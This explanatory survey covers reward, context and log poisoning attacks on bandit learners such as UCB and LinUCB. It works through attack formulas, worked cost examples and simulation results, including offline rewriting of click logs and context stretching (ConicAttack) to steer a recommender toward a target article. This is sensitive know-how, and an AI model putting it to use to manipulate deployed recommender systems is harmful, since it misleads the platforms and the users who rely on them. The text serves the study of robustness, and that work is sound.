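# Adversarial attacks on linear contextual and Gaussian process bandits: what an attacker needs to know

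## The learner, the attacker and the measure of success

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm, called the learner, chooses one action, or arm, from a set in each of T rounds. It receives a reward for that arm and finds out nothing about the others, so it can learn what an arm is worth only by choosing it. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. According to Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the original application was the design of medical trials. Today websites use such learners to pick headlines and advertisements. A learner's later choices depend on the rewards it has recorded, so anyone who can alter the record can influence those choices. Since 2018 researchers have worked out how large that influence is and how much tampering it requires.

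### Regret and confidence bounds

A learner that always repeats the arm with the best record can get stuck, because one unlucky reward at the start may bury the best arm for good. It therefore has to spend some rounds on arms that look worse, just to learn about them. Regret measures how much reward the learner loses along the way. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a and μ* for the largest of these means. If the learner chooses arm aₜ in round t, its regret after T rounds is

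R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

The difference μ* − μ(a) is the gap of arm a, the expected reward lost by choosing it once. If the best arm has a mean reward of 0.8 and the learner chooses an arm with a mean reward of 0.3 for 100 rounds, those rounds add 50 to its regret. A no-regret learner still has regret, but the total grows more slowly than T, so R(T)/T goes to zero, usually written R(T) = o(T).

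One family of no-regret learners uses upper confidence bounds. For each arm, the learner keeps the average reward so far and the number n of times it has chosen the arm. Slivkins adds a confidence radius of √(2 log T / n) to the average. With probability at least 1 − 2/T², every arm's true mean stays within its radius of the average in every round. The algorithm UCB1 then picks the arm with the highest sum of average and radius. An arm's sum can be high because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely chosen it, and either is a reason to try the arm.

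This rule limits how often the learner can choose a bad arm. Suppose UCB1 picks an arm with gap Δ. That arm's score must be at least the best arm's score, which is at least μ*, but it is also at most the arm's own true mean plus two radii. So Δ ≤ 2√(2 log T / n), which gives n ≤ 8 log T / Δ². With a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, that is about 440 choices. The worked example below shows why the square in the denominator matters so much to an attacker.

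### LinUCB and the two linear models

A news site usually knows something about each visitor and each article, and no single article suits everyone. Before choosing, the learner receives a context, which is a vector of numbers describing the current situation. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB, the best-known learner for this setting. On a Yahoo front-page dataset of over 33 million events, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context.

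LinUCB assumes that expected reward is linear. Let xₐ be the vector of d features that describes the current user together with arm a. The expected reward of arm a is xₐᵀθₐ: multiply each feature by a coefficient and add up. The coefficient vector θₐ is unknown. From the past rounds in which it chose arm a, the learner builds up a matrix Aₐ and a vector bₐ:

Aₐ = I + Σ x xᵀ and bₐ = Σ r x,

where x and r are the feature vector and the reward of each such round and I is the d × d identity matrix. Its estimate of the coefficients is

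θ̂ₐ = Aₐ⁻¹ bₐ.

This is ridge regression, that is, least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The learner then chooses the arm with the largest value of

xₐᵀθ̂ₐ + α √(xₐᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ xₐ).

The left-hand term is the predicted reward. The right-hand term is the width of the confidence interval, which is large when xₐ points in a direction that earlier rounds with arm a have hardly covered. The number α sets how much the learner explores. Theory gives α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2) for an interval that holds with probability 1 − δ, or about 2.4 for δ = 0.05, though Li and colleagues warn that this may be too cautious in practice. With a single feature that always equals 1, the width after n choices is α/√(n + 1), which has the same shape as the UCB1 radius. (GP-UCB, a relative, replaces the linear model with a Gaussian process, a flexible model of smooth functions.)

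The term "linear bandits" covers two different problems, and an attack on one may not work on the other. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) studies the version in which all arms see the same context xₜ in round t but each arm has its own parameter vector θₐ. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) studies the version in which each arm has its own fixed feature vector xₐ and all arms share one unknown vector θ. LinUCB exists for both. When θ is shared, it keeps one matrix and one estimate for all arms and uses λI in place of I, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

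When each arm has its own parameters, a false reward for one arm changes only that arm's estimate, so the attacker can deal with each rival separately. When the arms share a parameter, every false reward changes the predictions for all arms whose features overlap. Say the target has features (1, 0) and a rival has (1, 1). Lowering the rival's rewards lowers the estimates of both coefficients, so the target's prediction falls along with the rival's until genuine rewards correct it. Wang, Xu and Wang prove that, because of this coupling, no attack on LinUCB can succeed with only small total changes to the rewards in some shared-parameter environments. An assessor should establish which model a system uses before reading any theorem about it. The label "linear contextual bandit" is not enough to identify the model, because authors use it inconsistently.

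### What an assessor asks about the attacker

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) sorts the published attacks on linear contextual bandits by what the attacker can alter. In reward poisoning, the learner receives a false reward. In context poisoning, it receives a false description of the situation, while the true situation still determines the reward. In action poisoning, the attacker swaps the arm after the learner has chosen it, so the learner credits the reward to the wrong arm. Clicks on a ranked list are also a kind of reward, but they are complicated by how users read the list. Some attackers cannot change genuine interactions but can add records of fake ones.

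An attacker who can see the data may not be able to change it. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard set-up, in which the attacker sits between the world and the learner. The learner chooses an arm, the world produces a reward, and the attacker sees both before passing on the reward, changed or not. Jun and colleagues point out that large systems often choose arms, collect rewards and update the learner in separate modules. An assessor therefore needs to know who can change the data as it passes between modules.

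Attackers also differ in what they know beforehand. The strongest know the true means or the true parameter vector. Others know the learner's algorithm but not the means, or only the noise level of the rewards. "White-box" can refer to knowledge of the true parameters or of the algorithm, so an assessor can learn little from the term alone. Papers on defence tend to assume a worst-case attacker. The adversary in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), for example, knows the true parameter vector and every arm's features, and sees both the chosen arm and the random noise in its reward before acting. This assumption is sound for a defender but a weakness in a paper on attacks, because a real attacker would have to obtain all this information.

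Papers measure attack cost in different ways, most commonly as the sum of the sizes of all changes. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, use the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) for one of their settings, and Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, count fake records. The choice affects how attacks rank. For example, one change of size 10 and ten changes of size 1 have the same sum, but the single change is smaller by count (1 against 10) and larger by Euclidean norm (10 against about 3.2). The count suits an attacker who must invent a user for each record, while the sum suits one who fears that large changes will stand out.

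By the usual definition, an attack succeeds if the learner chooses the target in T − o(T) rounds while the total cost is o(T). This definition is asymptotic, so it can mislead about a particular T, where constants also matter. For example, a cost of 1,000·√T is o(T) but exceeds T for any horizon shorter than a million rounds.

An online attacker acts round by round while the learner runs. An offline attacker can alter a stored batch of data once, before the learner updates on it. Liu and Shroff showed that the offline problem is a convex optimisation for three common learners, so standard software can solve it. The learners are UCB, ε-greedy (which picks the arm with the best average but sometimes tries one at random) and Thompson sampling (which draws a plausible mean for each arm and picks the highest). The offline attacker aims only to make the learner choose the target in the next round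 with high probability. In their 2019 simulations, with five arms and batches of 1,000 rounds, every attack met this goal, and the Euclidean norm of the changes was less than 10% of that of the original rewards.

### Corruption before the choice, attack after it

Online attackers also differ in whether they act before or after the learner chooses an arm. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies the weaker kind, which acts before. In each round, the learner sets a probability for each arm, and the environment draws a reward for every arm. The adversary sees the probabilities and rewards and can change any of the rewards. The learner then draws its arm. The size of the attack in that round is the largest change to any arm's reward, whether or not the learner picks that arm. In the protocol of Jun and colleagues, the adversary acts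 after the learner chooses, and only the change to the reward the learner receives counts toward the size of the attack.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, use "corruption" when the adversary acts before seeing the learner's choice and "attack" when it acts afterwards, and they explain why the order matters. Suppose the adversary wants the best arm to look bad. An attacker lowers the arm's reward only in the rounds when the learner picks it, and there may be only about log T of these because the learner soon gives up on the arm. A corrupter can't tell which rounds those will be, so it has to lower the arm's reward in all T rounds. Learners built for the corruption setting exploit this by choosing arms at random, but this doesn't protect them against an attacker who sees the choice before acting.

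A learner that does not randomise loses this advantage. UCB and LinUCB compute their next choice from the data, so an adversary who has the data and knows the rule can compute it too. Lykouris and colleagues note that an adversary can predict a deterministic learner's choice and corrupt an arm just before the learner chooses it. Requiring an outsider to act before the choice therefore gives a LinUCB system little protection if the outsider can see the history.

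The order of steps in the protocol determines which results apply, and a paper's terminology doesn't reliably indicate that order. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* uses the term "corruption" throughout, but its adversary acts after the learner chooses an action.

| Work | What the adversary changes | What it sees and knows | How cost is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | rewards of any arms, before the learner draws its arm | all rewards of the round and the learner's probabilities, but not the arm | largest change in each round, summed |
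| Jun and colleagues, attack on UCB | reward of the chosen arm | chosen arm, true reward, learner's rule, noise level | sizes of changes, summed |
| Liu and Shroff, online attack | reward of the chosen arm | chosen arm, true reward, noise level | sizes of changes, summed |
| Zeng and colleagues | adds fake records before the learner starts | genuine past data, learner's rule, horizon, range of valid rewards | number of records |

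### Why steering a good learner is cheap

Most attacks on rewards are based on showing the learner exactly what it would see in a genuine problem where the target is the best arm. The attacker leaves the target's rewards unchanged and, whenever the learner picks another arm, reports a reward drawn from some fixed distribution whose mean is at least g below the target's mean.

In that false problem the learner's own guarantee works for the attacker. Each choice of an arm other than the target adds at least g to the regret, and the total regret is R(T). So the number N of such choices is at most R(T)/g. The attacker pays only in those rounds, so if no single change is larger than m, the total cost is at most

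m · N ≤ m · R(T)/g.

A no-regret learner chooses arms other than the target in o(T) rounds and chooses the target in the remaining T − o(T). UCB has regret of about log T / g when the gap is g, so it makes about log T / g² non-target choices. LinUCB with a shared parameter has a general regret guarantee of about √T, so the same argument allows about √T / g non-target choices. This is far more than for UCB, but still a vanishing share of the T rounds.

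The faster a learner settles on the best arm, the smaller the total attack needed to mislead it. Wang, Zuo and colleagues, adapting earlier results, state in a theorem that if an algorithm has regret R(T) without interference, some attack of total size on the order of R(T) can make its regret grow in proportion to T.

The attack can fail if the learner's guarantee does not hold in the false world. For the guarantee to hold, the false rewards must come from a fixed distribution and stay within the range the learner accepts. For a linear learner with shared parameters, they must also fit a linear model. If any of these conditions is not met, the attack may still work, but the proof no longer applies.

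Jun and colleagues first analyze the simplest case, an "oracle" attacker who knows the true means. This attacker lowers each rival arm's reward by the amount the rival's mean exceeds the target's, plus a small margin. If the learner's regret is of order log T, the total the attacker subtracts over T rounds is also of order log T. An attacker who doesn't know the means can instead subtract the same amount from every rival's reward, but this succeeds only if that amount exceeds the largest gap between a rival and the target. Otherwise, some rival remains the best arm and the learner keeps choosing it.

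If the attacker raised the target's rewards instead, it would have to alter rewards in nearly every round, because success means that the learner nearly always picks the target. Raising the target's reward by 0.6 in each of a million rounds adds up to a total change of about 600,000.

The attacker can instead lower a rival's rewards. In an example where the rewards are clicks, the target averages 0.3 per round and its only rival averages 0.8. The attacker removes some of the rival's clicks, so that the rival's average falls by m and trails the target's by m − 0.5. The learner then picks the rival about log T / (m − 0.5)² times, and the attacker removes m clicks per pick on average. In total, the attacker removes m log T / (m − 0.5)² clicks, up to a constant factor.

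| Average reduction m | Gap in the false world | Choices of the rival, per unit of log T | Cost, per unit of log T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 400 | 220 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 11.1 | 8.9 |

Increasing the change from 0.6 to 0.8 makes each intervention a third larger but cuts the number of interventions by a factor of nine. With Slivkins's constant of 8 and a million rounds, the bound on the total change to the rewards falls from about 6,600 to about 980. The smaller change leaves the rival only just behind the target, so the learner keeps trying the rival and the attacker has to intervene many more times.

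The formula's value keeps falling as m grows, but the attacker can remove only the clicks that exist, and at m = 0.8 it has removed all of the rival's. Jun and colleagues calculate that without such a floor, the best margin for a known horizon T grows like √(log T). With that margin, the learner barely returns to the rivals, and the attack cost falls to the order of √(log T) per rival.

The advice to leave the target alone also needs qualifying when rewards have a floor. If the target earns almost nothing, reducing a rival's reward to zero makes it hardly worse than the target, so the gap is too small to be useful. Zeng and colleagues proved in October 2026 that in such cases the attacks on UCB that need the least effort must devote a substantial part of it to promoting the target. Their attacker can only add fake records before the learner starts, and cannot change rewards as they come in.

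### Attacking without knowing the means

A real attacker seldom knows the true means, and Jun and colleagues designed the first attacks that can do without them. Their version of UCB scores each arm by its average plus 3σ√(log t / n), where σ is the noise level of the rewards, t the current round and n the number of times the learner has chosen the arm. The attacker lets the learner try each of the K arms once without interference. After that, whenever the learner picks a rival, the attacker makes the smallest reduction that brings the rival's reported average down to

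(target's average) − 2β(N) − Δ₀.

Here N is the number of times the learner has chosen the target, and β(N) = √((2σ²/N)·log(π²KN²/(3δ))) bounds the error of an average of N rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for all arms and rounds simultaneously. The term 2β(N) allows for the possibility that the target's average reward so far may be above its true mean. The attacker chooses the margin Δ₀.

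After such a reduction the rival's average lies at least Δ₀ below the target's, and it stays there until the learner picks the rival again. For that to happen, the rival's exploration bonus has to make up the difference, so 3σ√(log t / n) must be at least Δ₀, which gives n ≤ 9σ² log t / Δ₀². Adding up over the rivals, Jun and colleagues prove that the learner picks the target in at least

T − (K − 1)(2 + 9σ² log T / Δ₀²)

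rounds. With Δ₀ about equal to σ, the cost is of order log T times the sum of the rivals' leads over the target plus Kσ. An attacker who knows T in advance can pick a margin of order σ√(log T) and bring the growing part of the cost down to order Kσ√(log T). In a simulation of two arms over ten million rounds, the learner under attack chose the worse arm in all but two rounds. Left alone, it chose that arm 156 times.

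The arms from the example above illustrate how two interventions can be enough. The calculation uses means of 0.3 and 0.8, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and Δ₀ = 0.1, and ignores the noise. In round three UCB picks the rival. The target has a single observation, so 2β(1) is about 0.62, and the rival's average has to fall to about −0.42. That average already includes one genuine reward of 0.8, so the attacker must report −1.65. UCB then does not return to the rival for more than 100,000 rounds.

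The arithmetic also shows the attack's weakness. A system that records clicks cannot record a reward of −1.65, and in a system that accepts any number, the third-row value would look very odd. Jun and colleagues assumed that the attacker could lower rewards without limit, and said that bounded or discrete rewards would need new analysis. Much of the later work, including that of Zeng and colleagues, starts from this limitation.

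This attack also depends on knowing that the learner is UCB. Liu and Shroff set out to remove that requirement. Their attack, ACE (adaptive attack by constant estimation), keeps its own averages of the genuine rewards. When the learner picks a rival a, the attacker subtracts

(average of a) − (average of target) + β(Nₐ) + β(N),

or nothing if this is negative, with Nₐ and N the numbers of times the learner has chosen the rival and the target. The expression is an upper estimate of the rival's lead. It errs on the high side, so with high probability the reduction is always large enough to put the rival behind. The formula contains nothing about the learner. Liu and Shroff's theorem covers any learner with regret of order log T and puts the cost at the order of log T as well, with an extra term for the uncertainty in the estimates. They called it the first proof that no good bandit algorithm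 is immune.

ACE works without knowing the learner's algorithm, but it has to alter the rewards more than an attack tailored to that algorithm. In 2019 simulations with two arms and 100,000 rounds, its total changes to the rewards were slightly larger than those of Jun and colleagues' tailored attack against ε-greedy, and much larger against UCB. One likely reason is that ACE's safety margin shrinks as its estimates improve. The rival arm's false rewards then rise towards the target arm's, and UCB chooses the rival much more often when the gap is small.

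The same drift undermines the claim that ACE works against every learner. Garcelon and colleagues object that the learner's guarantee assumes fixed reward distributions, but under ACE the rewards of a rival arm no longer come from one. An algorithm with low regret in a stationary problem may behave very differently when rewards drift. The objection seems right, because Liu and Shroff's proof takes its key step from the case where the attacker reduces rewards by a constant amount, which causes no drift. In simulation, ACE did steer ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. Their theorem makes success plausible against an unfamiliar learner, but an assessor who needs certainty would want either a proof for that learner or an attack that keeps the altered reward distributions fixed.

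## Changing the rewards when each arm has its own parameters

In ACE, Liu and Shroff's attack, the false rewards drift as the attack's estimates improve, which weakens the proof. Garcelon and colleagues fix this for the linear model where each arm has its own parameter vector θₐ. Their method, Contextual ACE, puts the attacker between the users and the learner. The attacker sees the context, the chosen arm and the reward, and can change the reward. It doesn't know any θₐ. It knows in advance only the noise level σ of the rewards and a limit L on the length of the context vectors, which the learner also knows. The attack cost is the sum of the sizes of the changes.

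### Replacing a rival's rewards with noise

In the first attack, the attacker leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged. Whenever the learner picks another arm, the attacker replaces the reward with zero-mean noise of the same level σ.

The target keeps its true parameters, and every rival's reward now averages zero in every context, as if its parameter vector were zero. The false rewards come from a fixed distribution and fit a linear model, so the learner's regret guarantee applies in full. Each choice of a rival adds at least m to the regret, where m is the target's smallest expected reward in any context, so the learner chooses rivals at most R(T)/m times. This holds for every no-regret algorithm for this model. The proof bounds each change to a reward by the largest expected reward of any arm. This bound leaves out the noise in the old and new rewards, but the noise adds only a constant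 to each change on average, so the total change is still o(T).

Garcelon and colleagues assume that every arm's expected reward is above 0 and at most 1 in every context. The upper limit keeps each change small. The lower limit is essential because if the target's expected reward is −0.1 for some users, a rival with a reward of zero looks better for them, and the learner will keep showing them the rival. The same problem arises in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* with an attack that pushes rewards to zero, so its experiments let the adversary lower rewards to −1, the smallest reward possible there. With infinitely many contexts, positive expected rewards are not quite enough, because m could still be zero.

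To carry out this attack, the attacker has to know which arm the learner chose and roughly how noisy the rewards are. The attack doesn't use the context or the true reward, though the set-up lets the attacker see both, so someone who can overwrite rewards but not read them could carry it out. It also works for a target set of arms if the attacker leaves the rewards of every arm in the set unchanged.

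All this depends on each arm having its own parameters. If the arms share one parameter vector, there may be no θ that gives every rival a reward of zero and the target a positive reward, and the attack can then fail. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) proves that some targets are likewise out of reach at sublinear cost in linear Markov decision processes, where the learner's actions also influence the situations it meets next.

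### The cost against LinUCB

For LinUCB, Garcelon and colleagues give a specific bound. With probability at least 1 − Kδ, the learner chooses rivals at most

(64 K σ² λ S² / m²) · [d log((λ + TL²/d) / δ²)]²

times, where K is the number of arms, d the number of features, λ the ridge penalty and S a limit on the length of the vectors θₐ. When there is one target arm, the gap in the denominator is m, the target's own smallest expected reward. The rivals' true lead over the target does not appear. It affects only how much the attacker changes each reward.

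The bound grows as the square of log T, although the paper's abstract gives the cost as O(log T). The difference is modest at realistic horizons, but the smaller figure has no proof, and the paper doesn't print a derivation of the larger one. The constant is also somewhat suspect, because it shrinks to zero as λ does, even though a LinUCB learner with a tiny λ still tries every arm at least once.

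An example with click rates shows how far the bound can be from the actual result. A site has two equally common kinds of readers and two articles. The target article gets clicks from 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second, while its rival gets them from 60% and 50%. The context's two features only indicate the kind of reader, so LinUCB in effect keeps a separate click rate for each article and kind. Noise with mean zero would give impossible values, so the attacker uses the cruder version of the attack and deletes every click on the rival.

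Garcelon and colleagues set the width of LinUCB's confidence interval at β/√(n + λ) in this case, where n counts how often the learner has shown that article to that kind of reader, and

β = σ√(d log((1 + L²(1 + N)/λ)/δ)) + S√λ,

with N the article's total count. The calculation below takes σ = 0.5, which is safe for clicks, λ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and L = S = 1, and ignores random fluctuations. The rival's estimated click rate is zero, so the learner shows it only while its interval reaches above the target's score. Over a million rounds that happens about 190 times with the first kind of reader and 50 times with the second. The attacker deletes 60% of 190 clicks and 50% of 50, or some 140 in total. If the random fluctuations are as unfavourable as the confidence intervals allow, the learner shows the rival about 1,090 times. The general bound, with the same numbers, allows 160,000.

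The number of clicks the attacker must delete depends largely on the target's click rate among the readers least likely to click it. If that rate among the first kind of reader were 2% instead of 20%, the learner would show them the rival about 16,000 times, and the attacker would have to delete nearly 10,000 clicks. The general bound would then exceed the horizon and be uninformative. An assessor estimating how much an attacker must change the rewards should therefore first check the target's lowest expected reward.

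### Lowering rewards only as far as necessary

Reporting zero for a popular arm is a large change, and an attacker may face a limit on how much it can change in one round. The second attack carries the idea of ACE over to contexts. The attacker runs its own regression for each arm on the genuine rewards, which gives it a lower confidence bound ℓ(x) on the target's expected reward in context x and an upper confidence bound uₐ(x) on that of the rival a. When the learner picks the rival, the attacker computes

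C = (1 − γ) · ℓ(x) − uₐ(x)

and, if C is negative, adds it to the reward, though it never subtracts more than 1. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the rival's false reward averages at most (1 − γ) times the target's, or at most zero where the cap applies. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far behind the rival ends up. With accurate estimates, a target worth 0.4, a rival worth 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the attacker subtracts 0.3 and the rival appears to be worth 0.2. The first attack would have taken off the full 0.5.

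On simulated data, the total size of the changes to the rewards hardly depended on γ, except when γ was near zero. In that case the rival arm looks almost as good as the target, and the learner picks the target far less often. This attack, too, fails when the size of each change is very tightly limited.

The attacker needs more information in this version. It must see the context and the true reward as well as the arm, and must know enough about the problem (σ, L and S) to build valid confidence bounds. It still doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm. But nobody has proved that the attack works against ordinary learners such as LinUCB. The false rewards drift as the confidence bounds tighten over time, so the objection that Garcelon and colleagues raised against ACE also applies to their own second attack. They acknowledge this and rely on experiments.

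Garcelon and colleagues do have a proof for learners such as Exp4, an algorithm for "adversarial" bandits, in which rewards may change arbitrarily over time. Exp4 uses a set of experts, each of which recommends arms for the current context, and gives more weight to those whose recommendations have earned more reward. Its guarantee compares it with the best expert and holds for any sequence of rewards, so drifting rewards don't invalidate the proof. Both attacks succeed against such a learner with a total change to the rewards that grows sublinearly, provided that some expert recommends the target in nearly every round. For Exp4, the bound on how often the learner chooses a non-target arm grows like √T, faster than for LinUCB. For adversarial bandits without contexts, *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) later proved that an attacker can steer any no-regret algorithm by changing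 rewards. It also showed that no attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can do so with a total change of lower order.

### How the attacks performed in simulation

Garcelon and colleagues tested both attacks in 2020 on four learners: LinUCB, ε-greedy, Exp4 and LinTS, the linear form of Thompson sampling. They ran each learner on 40 random problems of a million rounds. The synthetic problems had ten arms, ten possible contexts and 30 features. Others came from two public datasets, the joke ratings of Jester (40 jokes and 19,181 users) and the film ratings of MovieLens. Eight of Exp4's ten experts gave random advice, one always recommended the target and one always recommended the best arm. Without an attack, the learners chose the target in between 0.3% and 11.1% of rounds. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which they chose it under attack.

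| Learner | Synthetic, first attack | Synthetic, second attack | Jester, first | Jester, second | MovieLens, first | MovieLens, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 99.6% | 99.6% | 86.2% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| LinTS | 97.8% | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.7% | 84.6% | 99.0% |
| ε-greedy | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Exp4 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 93.4% | 93.6% |

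The paper's text gives slightly different figures. It reports that on synthetic data every learner chose the target over 97.8% of the time under the first attack and over 99.4% under the second. On real data, the lowest rate it reports is 77.0%, for LinTS under the first attack.

The attack with a proof did no better than the one without, and did much worse against LinTS, even though it places rivals further behind the target in the long run. This is probably because the attacker's confidence bounds are so wide in the early rounds that the attack without a proof usually subtracts the full 1. That pushes rivals' rewards below zero, for example from an expected 0.3 to −0.7, and quickly turns the learner away from them. If so, the attack without a proof succeeds partly by using negative rewards, which a system recording clicks could never contain.

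The theorem covers LinTS on Jester, but its guarantee is asymptotic, and after a million rounds the learner was still picking jokes other than the target more than a fifth of the time. With 40 arms and 35 features to learn about, a million rounds may be too few for the guarantee to hold. The attacker had intervened in over 200,000 of those rounds, which is a lot by most standards.

The theory has advanced little since. In May 2026, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* still named just two works on poisoning the rewards of linear contextual bandits, Garcelon and colleagues' and the older *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018). *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) criticises earlier attack models for allowing unlimited changes to the reward in every round. Its own attacks stay within the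 limits on rewards, but they apply only to learners without contexts. The same is true of the attacks Zeng and colleagues published in 2026.

### Rewriting the log before training

Ma and colleagues consider a news site that collects clicks during the day and updates its learner at night. Before the update, the attacker changes past rewards in the stored data. It knows the learner's algorithm and has the complete log. It wants the learner to choose the target arm when a user with one particular context x* arrives after the update, which is a narrower aim than in the online attacks.

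Let yₐ be the list of logged rewards for arm a and Δₐ the list of changes to them. The attacker solves

minimise Σₐ ‖Δₐ‖² subject to: score of target ≥ score of a + ε, for every rival a,

where the scores are the upper confidence bounds that the learner will compute for x* from the altered rewards, and ε is a small margin. The problem is easy for standard software. LinUCB's predictions are linear in the logged rewards, and the widths of its intervals depend on the logged contexts but not on the rewards. The constraints are therefore linear and the objective is a sum of squares, which makes this a quadratic program.

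Changing the reward of a record with context xᵢ by one unit moves the prediction for x* by xᵢᵀAₐ⁻¹x*, where Aₐ is the matrix LinUCB keeps for that arm. The optimal attack changes each of the arm's rewards in proportion to this number, so rewards from users similar to x* change the most. The attack lowers these rewards for a rival arm and raises them for the target arm. Raising the target's rewards is practical here because an offline attacker changes the data only once.

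The attack can be impossible if the log has too little data. Suppose x* is orthogonal to every context in which the learner chose the target. Then no reward in the log affects the target's prediction for x*, which stays at zero, and the target's score depends only on the width of its interval. Ma and colleagues prove that the problem has no solution exactly when this orthogonality holds for both the target and some rival, and the target's width does not exceed the rival's by at least ε. Without relevant data, the width is α‖x*‖/√λ. LinUCB uses the same α for every arm, so the two widths are equal and the second condition is met automatically. More data makes more contexts vulnerable, and in a well-filled log only the zero vector is safe. The theorem assumes the attacker can write any number into the log, so it doesn't guarantee success where rewards can only be 0 or 1.

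In a simulation with five arms, ten features and 1,000 logged rounds, the target was always the arm with the lowest score for x*. All 100 attacks succeeded. In one of them, the target's score rose from 0.097 to 0.605, while the scores of the two leading arms fell from 0.959 and 0.818 to 0.604. The median ratio of the Euclidean norm of the reward changes to that of the original rewards was 0.26. Ma and colleagues took this to mean that the attacker has to manipulate about 26% of the rewards, but the ratio doesn't measure how many rewards were changed, since shifting every reward by a quarter of its size would give 0.25.

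The second experiment used real clicks from a log of 8,000 visits to the Yahoo front page, covering 20 articles over a few hours in May 2009. The altered rewards had to be 0 or 1, like the clicks, so the attacker first solved the problem with rewards between 0 and 1 and then rounded them. It tried 10,000 rounding thresholds and kept the one that worked with the fewest changes.

| Target context | Appearances in the test data | Rewards changed, of 8,000 | Ratio of norms | Test users shown a different article |
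|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 82 | 0.572 | 53.9% |
| Middling | 106 | 9 | 0.189 | 7.5% |
| Least frequent | 1 | 19 | 0.275 | 50.4% |

All three attacks worked, and every change was a false click on the target article. The changes made up at most 1% of the log, but nearly all the logged rewards were zeros. The ratios of norms imply that the log held only about 250 genuine clicks, spread over 20 articles. Adding 82 to a single article therefore raises its click rate conspicuously, although it changes only one record in a hundred.

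As the last column shows, two of the attacks, each aimed at a single context, changed the article that the learner chose for about half of all test users. In simulations, the median share of affected contexts fell as the number of features grew, from 43.5% with the fewest features to 3.5% with the most. A defender would therefore have less to notice when the learner uses many features for each user.

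The attacker's control is guaranteed only until the next update, when new genuine data enter the log. Garcelon and colleagues describe a way to make it permanent for a LinUCB learner that updates in batches, if the attacker can alter contexts as well as rewards. In the first batch, the attacker rewrites one record for each feature of each rival arm, setting the reward to zero and that feature to an enormous value. LinUCB then estimates the rivals' rewards to be near zero with so little uncertainty that, with high probability, it never picks a rival again. In the two-article example above, two records would be enough for a million rounds. But by the paper's formula, each would need a context vector about 4,700 times as long as any genuine one, and a simple range check on the inputs would reject it.

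## Changing the contexts the learner sees

That batch attack combined enormous contexts with false rewards. Garcelon and colleagues also study attacks that change only the contexts. The attacker then can't lower a rival arm's rewards, so it can only pair genuine rewards with contexts that make them look poor.

The attacker also acts earlier than in reward poisoning. It sees the true context xₜ and passes on a context x̃ₜ before the learner chooses an arm. The attack cost for the round is the Euclidean length of the change, ‖x̃ₜ − xₜ‖. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) calls context poisoning harder to carry out than reward or action poisoning, because the attacker has to act before it sees the learner's choice. This is less of an obstacle against LinUCB, because its choices are predictable.

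### Stretching contexts to shrink a rival's estimate

Garcelon and colleagues designed ConicAttack for LinUCB. The attacker first predicts which arm LinUCB would choose given the true context xₜ. If it is a target arm, the attacker passes the context on unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker multiplies the context by a factor α greater than 1 and passes on αxₜ.

Stretching the context doesn't change the current choice. It multiplies both an arm's predicted reward and the width of its confidence interval by α, so all the scores rise in the same proportion. LinUCB still chooses the rival and receives the rival's genuine reward. The attack corrupts LinUCB's record, which now pairs a reward earned in context x with the context αx.

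The attacker does this every time LinUCB chooses a rival, so all of the rival's records have this form. From them, ridge regression computes

θ̃ₐ = (λI + Σ α² x xᵀ)⁻¹ Σ α r x = (1/α) · ((λ/α²)I + Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ Σ r x.

The right-hand side is an ordinary ridge estimate with a smaller penalty, divided by α. The learner's estimate of the rival's parameters therefore approaches θₐ/α. The confidence interval for the rival in an ordinary context also narrows by a factor of α. The target's records come only from rounds in which the attacker didn't stretch the context, so the estimate of the target's parameters stays correct.

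Suppose the target arm's expected reward is at least ν = 0.5 in every context and no arm's is above 1. The attacker sets α = 2/ν = 4. The next time the same user arrives, a rival arm worth 0.8 looks worth 0.2, and a rival worth 1 looks worth 0.25. Every rival therefore looks at least 0.25 worse than the target, and LinUCB picks a rival again only while its confidence interval is wide enough to cover that difference. Using 2/ν is cautious and suits an attacker who knows little about the rivals. An attacker who knew that no rival's expected reward ever exceeds 1.6 times the target's could use any α above 1.6.

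The attack makes the context lengths look odd but doesn't show up in the learner's prediction errors. When the attacker stretches a context, LinUCB multiplies the longer context by the shrunken parameters and predicts xᵀθₐ, which is exactly the rival arm's mean reward.

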